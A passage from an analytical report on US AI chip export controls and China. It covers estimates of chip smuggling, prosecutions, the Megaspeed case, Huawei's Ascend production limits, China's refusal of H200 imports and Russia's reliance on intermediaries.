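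Buyers in other countries did the same. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world from May. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March, up 366 per cent from a year earlier. Some of these machines may have been meant for resale to China, but Malaysian data centres also had good reason to buy early. The Trump administration cancelled the rule two days before companies had to comply.

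High-bandwidth memory was easier to stockpile because companies can store it until the processors are ready. Rumours of the December 2024 restrictions on it circulated for months beforehand. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks by the time the restrictions came, enough for 1.6 million of its accelerators.

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, as the Dutch controls were about to take effect. ASML attributed much of the rise to old orders it had been too busy to fill. But Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment stayed high and reached almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

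These stockpiles lose value at different rates. An accelerator is outdated after a few years, and a stack of memory can go into only one accelerator. A lithography machine can produce chips for decades if its owner can maintain it. The lithography machines China bought in 2023 and 2024 may therefore do more to reduce American leverage than all the A800s.

### How much smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips leave few records, so researchers estimate the total from the cases that come to light. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives the best-known early estimate. It models two routes described in press reports: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies that buy large lots and pass some of them on. Because the number of such companies and the size of their purchases were unknown, it uses Monte Carlo simulation, which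 repeatedly draws random values from plausible ranges and records the spread of the results. The median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, and the results ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though sellers can advertise chips they do not have.

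Epoch AI reached a higher figure by two methods. It counts in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's computing power against that of an H100. The first method starts from indictments and investigative reports. Epoch discounts each allegation for the chance that it is false or that the chips never reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks gets detected:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that is true ÷ share detected

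Epoch's median estimate is that 25 per cent of smuggled chips are detected, which implies about four smuggled chips in total for each one in a known case. But the plausible range is 10 to 80 per cent, so the total could be as high as ten or little more than one. Epoch chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000.

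Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a third estimate. Epoch compiled all three, which the table gives in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | none given | none given |
| Zakaria | none given | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

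The three estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward, Epoch's second method is partly based on the CNAS model, and all three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have reason to mislead Malaysian customs but little reason to mislead Chinese officials, because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although customs records do not show which chips the servers contained.

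Documents that name particular chips confirm far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly the six months to January 2026.

Epoch's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power located in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips make up closer to a quarter of that total. CNAS's estimate for 2024 was much lower, at about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year. The leading chip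 designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so smuggled chips made up roughly 3 per cent of that supply, about as much computing power as one American developer, xAI, had at the end of 2025.

### The prosecutions

In the largest American case, prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro, including an executive, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many servers, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. Supermicro had told the Financial Times for its 2025 article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that it complied with all export rules, and the newspaper had found no suggestion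 that the company knew of any smuggling.

Other cases are much smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in a case involving about 1,800 H100s. Prosecutors in Florida said the defendants had exported 400 A100s through a supposed property firm, Janford Realtor. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

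American export controls are not part of Singapore's law, so it prosecutes on other grounds. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers worth $390 million would end up. In November 2026 it charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

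### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg calculated that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, but nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 or so.

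The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia says that Commerce had allowed it to send parts and replacements, which seems unlikely to explain so many new chips. Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November that the government had said Nvidia did not need to stop supplying Megaspeed.

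The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), US authorities had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Chinese government denied this, and President Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he had no idea. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. He resigned on 12 November, a day after The New York Times reported a second affair, with an executive who reported to him. That day Megaspeed said it took American export law "extremely seriously", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

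The resignation removed the most influential advocate of selling American chips to China. It also drew attention to how slowly the government had acted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). If so, the government had weighed enforcement against its trade truce with China.

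On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, including Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Singapore's police had found no offence but had warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026). Singapore's investigation continues. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that he did not want companies using Singapore to get around them, according to *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (IANS, 2026).

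Megaspeed may have been mainly a rental business. Reuters examined 110 of its internal contract approvals, covering about $13.3 billion in deals for restricted Nvidia hardware. That total counts deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, and Reuters could not establish which deals were fulfilled. The records include $3.6 billion in refundable deposits from Apex under an agreement to supply computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). Under such agreements, the customer typically uses chips that stay in a data centre abroad, which American rules generally allowed before November 2026. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

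The outcome also affects the smuggling estimates. Epoch's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch allows that no Megaspeed chips may have gone to China. If investigators find all of Megaspeed's missing chips in Southeast Asia, the total will fall by nearly two-fifths.

### Whether smuggling makes the controls futile

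The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in the three months after the H20 ban. The most widely available was the B200, one of Nvidia's best chips at the time. One person the newspaper quoted in July 2025 said that export controls would not keep Nvidia's most advanced products out of China. Chinese start-ups told other reporters that restricted chips were easy to get.

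Defenders of the controls reply that smuggling is still expensive, slow and risky for buyers. The evidence on price is mixed. Epoch reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one case an order worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. But a September 2024 report cited by CNAS found that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unlikely in a severe shortage.

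Sellers outside China bear most of the risk of smuggling, and for years that risk was small. CNAS calculated that three reported smuggling operations had probably earned $140 million, while the bureau responsible had about $55 million a year to enforce the controls. The recent charges have raised the risk, and Epoch thinks they may reduce the flow of chips. Determined buyers seem to face only a short delay. According to the Supermicro indictment, B200s were diverted from April 2025, only months after Nvidia began shipping them in volume.

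A better defence of the controls is that they limit how much computing power China gets. By Epoch's count, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other newly restricted countries had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. American companies have since increased their spending enormously, so China's share might have fallen even without the controls. Still, Chinese companies would very probably have bought more in an open market. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

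Smuggling reduces what the United States can ask for in return for legal sales. If a Chinese company can buy a server on the black market for one and a half times the normal price, a licence lets it avoid the mark-up and the risk, and get technical support. The company will not concede much more than those benefits are worth for chips it could have smuggled. But smugglers cannot supply whole industries, so the United States keeps more leverage over large purchases.

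Smuggled chips and chips that fall below the export thresholds have also kept Chinese developers using Nvidia's products. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 with known training hardware had been trained on Chinese chips. When the United States blocked the H20 in 2025, some buyers turned to smugglers, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei also overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's leading source of AI computing power. Stricter enforcement against smugglers would probably push more buyers to Huawei.

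## From 2019: replacing foreign chips with domestic ones

### Subsidies and customers

The Chinese government was funding a domestic chip industry long before the United States restricted AI accelerators. In 2014 it set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, which raised 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion) to buy stakes in chip companies. The government's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target for the country to produce 70 per cent of the chips it needed by 2025.

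The money bought less than the planners had hoped. In 2021 factories in China made about 17 per cent of the chips sold there, and many of those factories belonged to foreign companies. Chinese-owned firms made only about 7 per cent. One company in Wuhan promised 7-nanometre chips and collapsed without making any. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, more than four years after its foreign rivals. (These names label generations of manufacturing, and no part of the chip actually has that size.)

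Chinese suppliers also lacked demanding customers. Phone makers and internet companies could buy better chips abroad, so they had little reason to help a domestic supplier through its early failures. Even Huawei had TSMC make the processors it designed, including its first large AI accelerator, the Ascend 910, in 2019.

After the US government restricted Huawei in 2019, the company, one of the world's largest chip buyers, needed Chinese suppliers. It set up an investment arm that took stakes in dozens of them. When Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020, it moved its designs to SMIC, and in August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The October 2022 US export rule gave every Chinese AI company a similar reason to look for domestic chips. In 2024 the state-backed Big Fund raised a third round of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two rounds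 together.

The government then began to order companies to buy Chinese chips. According to press reports, it told state-funded data centres in late 2025 to use only domestic AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes a home market "increasingly mandated to adopt local silicon". The self-sufficiency policy predates the controls, but the controls brought domestic chipmakers customers that subsidies had not.

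### Fine circuits without extreme ultraviolet light

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k describes how well the rest of the process works. ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. With a k of 0.27, close to the practical limit, the narrowest line they can print is about 39 nanometres wide. With equally wide gaps between lines, the pattern repeats every 78 nanometres, whereas the densest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print such wiring in one exposure, but the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet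 machine to China.

SMIC therefore uses multipatterning. It prints part of a layer, etches it, and then prints the lines that belong in between. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money, can introduce defects, and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. A 5-nanometre chip needs still more exposures. Epoch AI expects this method to keep SMIC at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its 2026 chips.

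Defects are much more damaging to large chips than to small ones. If they fall evenly across a silicon wafer, the share of working chips, called the yield, falls exponentially with chip area:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

Defects ruin a greater share of large chips than of small ones, as Epoch AI illustrates with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of these processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. Real losses are smaller than this calculation suggests, because designers can switch off a faulty section and still sell the chip.

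Huawei seems to have designed its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, around this problem. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18 per cent to 35 per cent, so each wafer would provide about twice as much working silicon. But they also leave less room on each chip for arithmetic circuits.

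The 950 is a better test than the 910C of what China can make by itself, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary in 2024, despite the export controls.

Huawei hopes to get around the limit on density by stacking one layer of logic circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first stacked phone processor, in 2026, fits 54 per cent more transistors into the same area and uses 41 per cent less power. American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers, so China can still import them. But Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Both layers of a stack must work, which is less likely when the dies are large. In Epoch's example, half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would.

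### High-bandwidth memory

In 2026, the supply of memory limits Huawei's output more than lithography does. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, had barely begun making high-bandwidth memory by January. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Huawei responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Memory speed matters more in the second stage, when the model writes its answer. The 950PR is meant for the first stage and apparently uses cheaper, slower memory that CXMT can already supply in volume. The 950DT, meant for the second stage, gets the scarce high-bandwidth memory and reads data from memory two and a half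 times as fast.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign memory, stockpiled before 2025 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | foreign memory smuggled in 2026 |

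About a third of the 1.5 million chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and that third provides roughly two-fifths of the computing power. The split is uncertain because Epoch inferred the smuggled amounts from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, but the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It calculates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei will probably make more than that, because the calculation leaves out smuggling and chips with slower memory, which account for half of the 2026 chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Epoch estimates that its output would be only 11 per cent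 of Nvidia's.

### Software and very large systems

Programmers have written AI software for Nvidia's CUDA tools since 2007, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the Chinese software "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and concludes that Chinese developers will train on Western chips whenever they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers sent to help, and went back to Nvidia.

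Exclusion can help the excluded by giving domestic chipmakers more users, whose feedback improves the software. Developers who push a chip to its limits find faults, and the supplier fixes them for later developers. Nvidia has benefited from this process for years. Huawei now gets the same kind of feedback because Chinese developers cannot buy enough Nvidia chips. Huawei's chip division says that software was the main barrier and that the situation has changed in the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). DeepSeek has released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier for others to use.

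The most demanding work has been the slowest to move to domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. In September, AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) cited analysts who said that Chinese training still often relied on American chips.

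Huawei is strongest at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks with 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack. Huawei planned a system with 8,192 chips for late 2026, and in September it presented the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which has 15,488.

A larger system is not necessarily better, because data may move more slowly between its chips. All the chips in Nvidia's rack can send data to one another at full speed simultaneously. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips but cannot do it with thousands. Its 8,192-chip system has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Data travels directly between neighbouring chips but passes through several shared links, which may be congested, to reach distant ones. Software must therefore keep related calculations on nearby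 chips. This design suits some models, especially those made up of many small specialised parts that exchange very short messages. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the gap with Nvidia in practice, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell by how much.

### How many Ascends match an Nvidia cluster

Suppose an American company runs 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Each is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, while an Ascend 910C is worth about 0.76, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The number of Ascends needed for the same computing power is:

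10,000 × 2.5 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 33,000

The Nvidia chips would need about 20 megawatts, assuming that an eight-chip server draws about 14 kilowatts and that networking and storage add roughly a tenth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the 33,000 Ascends would need about 52 megawatts. Neither total includes cooling.

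The new Ascend 950DT is no better by this measure. Epoch's projection for the site's next building implies that the same task would take about 50,000 of these chips and 90 megawatts.

| Chip | Number needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Ascend 910C | 33,000 | 52 |
| Ascend 950DT | 50,000 | 90 |

The comparison makes the 910C look stronger than it is. The chip has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format that many newer models use, so Epoch rates it by its 16-bit speed. If the same task were done in 8-bit arithmetic, it would take about twice as many 910Cs. Weaker software would further raise the number of chips needed for either Ascend model. If the Ascends were only four-fifths as efficient as the Nvidia chips, the company would need 41,000 910Cs instead of 33,000.

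China can afford the extra electricity. Running the 910Cs all year would take about 280 million kilowatt-hours more than running the B300s. At 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $14 million, while the B300s would cost around $400 million to buy. The larger problem is finding 33,000 910Cs when Huawei makes too few of them.

### Output and market share in 2026

Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's by this measure. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, so its production has nearly doubled. But because Nvidia is also improving its chips, Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. In June, analysts cited in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) called the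 Ascend 950 roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 "by some measures". The 950DT's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, but its arithmetic is only about half as fast.

Huawei looks far more successful within China, though the figures seem to conflict. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market before the controls. The broker Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent in 2025, and predicted that Nvidia would fall to 8 per cent in 2026 while Huawei rose to about 50. In late September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascends were already outselling Nvidia's chips in China. Two weeks later the market research firm IDC put Nvidia ahead, counting 678,000 Nvidia accelerators and 572,000 from Huawei in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

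| Source | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | before the controls | about 95% | none given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each source counts as a sale. Nvidia could legally sell very little to China in early 2026. ServerNews reports that Nvidia's first small batches of H200s brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of its financial year. Legal deliveries on that scale cannot account for 678,000 chips in six months. IDC did not say which products it had counted, including whether it counted the B200 and B300, which cannot legally be shipped to China, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If IDC counted chips that arrived through middlemen, and Xu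 and Bernstein counted only official sales, all three could be right. Xu also spoke three months after IDC's period ended, when Huawei was making more chips, and he acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. He has an interest in his claim, as Huang did in the 95 per cent figure, which supported his case for looser controls.

IDC also counts units, regardless of each chip's computing power. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would have supplied about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they had all been H20s, well below Huawei's total, and 1.7 million if they had all been B300s, several times Huawei's total.

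Chinese suppliers as a group have gained. Nine of the 11 that IDC tracks increased their shipments from a year earlier. Alibaba's chip division had 7 per cent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that specialised accelerators such as the Ascend outsold graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes, over the first half of the year as a whole.

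These gains have not yet given other countries much of an alternative to Nvidia. Huawei has looked at markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to a 2026 article in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. But *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September the company postponed a wider launch abroad because it could not meet demand at home. It supplies only a small number of foreign customers. For now, most governments that want to bargain with Washington cannot point to a large offer of Huawei's Ascend chips.

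### Horinger and Colossus 2

Market shares show who supplies China, but not how much computing power it gets. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye started from satellite images. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the servers below can use. One group of buildings had too little cooling for AI. Four others had enough for 286 megawatts, and moving fans and water vapour showed that three of these were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

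Colossus 2, an American site, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the combined power of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Epoch's researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which they project will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Even the top of that range is an eighth of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites could mislead if Chinese companies spread their chips over more places, but the national figures also suggest that China lacks chips rather than buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56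 in the United States. China thus has more than two-fifths of the American capacity for servers of all kinds, but about a seventh of the American AI computing power by Epoch's count.

Huawei has replaced much of what Nvidia used to sell in China. Because export controls have kept that market small, even a company that dominates it can leave its customers short of computing power.

### The H200 offer

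In late 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a Hopper-generation chip, like the H100, and calculates at the same speed but has more and faster memory. It is more than six times as fast as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months. In January 2026 the US government began to review export applications individually, subject to security conditions.

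The US government also wanted 25 per cent of the proceeds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports. So the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, went to China through the United States, which collected a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Critics thought the United States was conceding too much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. Those H200s would supply more than three times as much computing power as all of Huawei's 2026 chips.

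China took far fewer. By the time Nvidia had permission to sell, the Chinese government was steering companies towards domestic chips and requiring them to get approval for imports. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong warehouses because the authorities would not let them into mainland China, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026), which cites Reuters. Officials occasionally let some through, but they did not want China to become more dependent on American technology, even though Huawei and Cambricon could not meet the demand.

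That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At around $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would cover fewer than 100,000 H200s. Nvidia may not have booked most of the chips as Chinese sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. If the figure is right, the government was keeping out computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

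On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Its forecast for the next quarter included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

China's refusals had already made the business unreliable, but the timing suggests American politics also mattered. Huang had resigned in the Megaspeed scandal only five days earlier, and the US government had issued new export rules on 16 November. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).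 Some Chinese customers were evidently still getting chips when Nvidia stopped, since sales had been $2.4 billion in one quarter.

### Why a state would refuse chips it had wanted

After the United States reversed its policy on the H20 more than once in 2025, a Chinese company that planned around the H200 had to expect that it might lose access at short notice. Xu said that Chinese chips were slower than foreign ones, but that their supply was certain.

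The choice resembles a decision about insurance. Let B be the value of the extra computing power that imports provide now. Let L be the loss if the imports stop later and domestic suppliers are weaker because nobody bought from them. If p is the probability that the imports stop, refusing them makes sense when:

p × L > B

A company that buys foreign chips gets the full benefit B, but most of the loss L falls on others. Buying Ascends instead would help Huawei improve its software and fund its next chip, which benefits every later customer. Companies will therefore buy more foreign chips than is good for the country, so the government has a reason to stop them. The same reasoning explains why it let in some H200s, because Chinese chips are a poor substitute when training the most advanced models, and B is large there. China loses less by refusing foreign chips when its companies can use smuggled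 ones or rent computing power abroad.

American officials had given the Chinese government another reason to be wary. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Later that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20, including a way to disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such a feature.

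Refusing the H200 may also have been a bargaining tactic. Accepting the chips eagerly would have confirmed that they were worth a concession. In 2025 Chinese negotiators reportedly asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory instead. More memory would let Huawei make more of its own accelerators, whereas H200s would have taken customers from it. American leverage over China thus seems to have shifted from finished chips to the memory and machines needed to make them.

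Refusing foreign chips has left Chinese companies with less computing power at a time when AI is improving very quickly, and a better Ascend in 2030 may not make up for models they could not train in 2026. The government was willing to accept this loss, but that doesn't mean the loss was small.

### Russia without a chip industry to build on

The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted chip sales to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian companies had designed their own processors, the Elbrus and the Baikal, but they relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC soon stopped. The country's largest chip factory, Mikron, near Moscow, makes chips at 90 nanometres and above, a level that the leading manufacturers reached around 2004.

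The Russian government announced a plan to spend 3.19 trillion roubles (about $38 billion) on electronics and make 28-nanometre chips by 2030. Even if the plan succeeds, Russia will be about two decades behind the leaders. Russian and Belarusian engineers have built a lithography machine that can print features of 350 nanometres, a mid-1990s standard. Even packaging finished chips proved difficult, and in 2024 the Russian press reported that more than half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective.

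China began from a much stronger position than Russia. Before the controls, it had SMIC, large chip designers, experienced packaging firms and a huge electronics industry that would buy their products. It also had time to stockpile machines and memory. Russia had little of this, and its market was too small to pay for a modern factory. It lost access within days of the invasion, though it had received warnings.

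Russia therefore relies on other countries. Yandex and Sberbank, its leading AI developers, had bought Nvidia chips before the war. Since it began, Russian buyers have obtained more through middlemen, including servers with H100s that an Indian pharmaceutical company exported in 2024. Most of Russia's ordinary chips now come from China or through Hong Kong, and Russian developers have built some models on open Chinese ones. At the end of 2024 President Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI.

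For Russia, substitution has mostly meant changing suppliers. Whatever influence the United States had over Russia's chip purchases has passed to China. But China cannot meet Russia's demand with Huawei's Ascend chips while Huawei cannot supply its own customers, and large Chinese firms risk American sanctions if they sell to Russia openly.

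## From 2023: renting computing power abroad

Chinese companies can rent time on restricted chips in other countries and use them over the internet, without buying or smuggling them. American law generally allowed this until November 2026.

### The difference between shipping and renting

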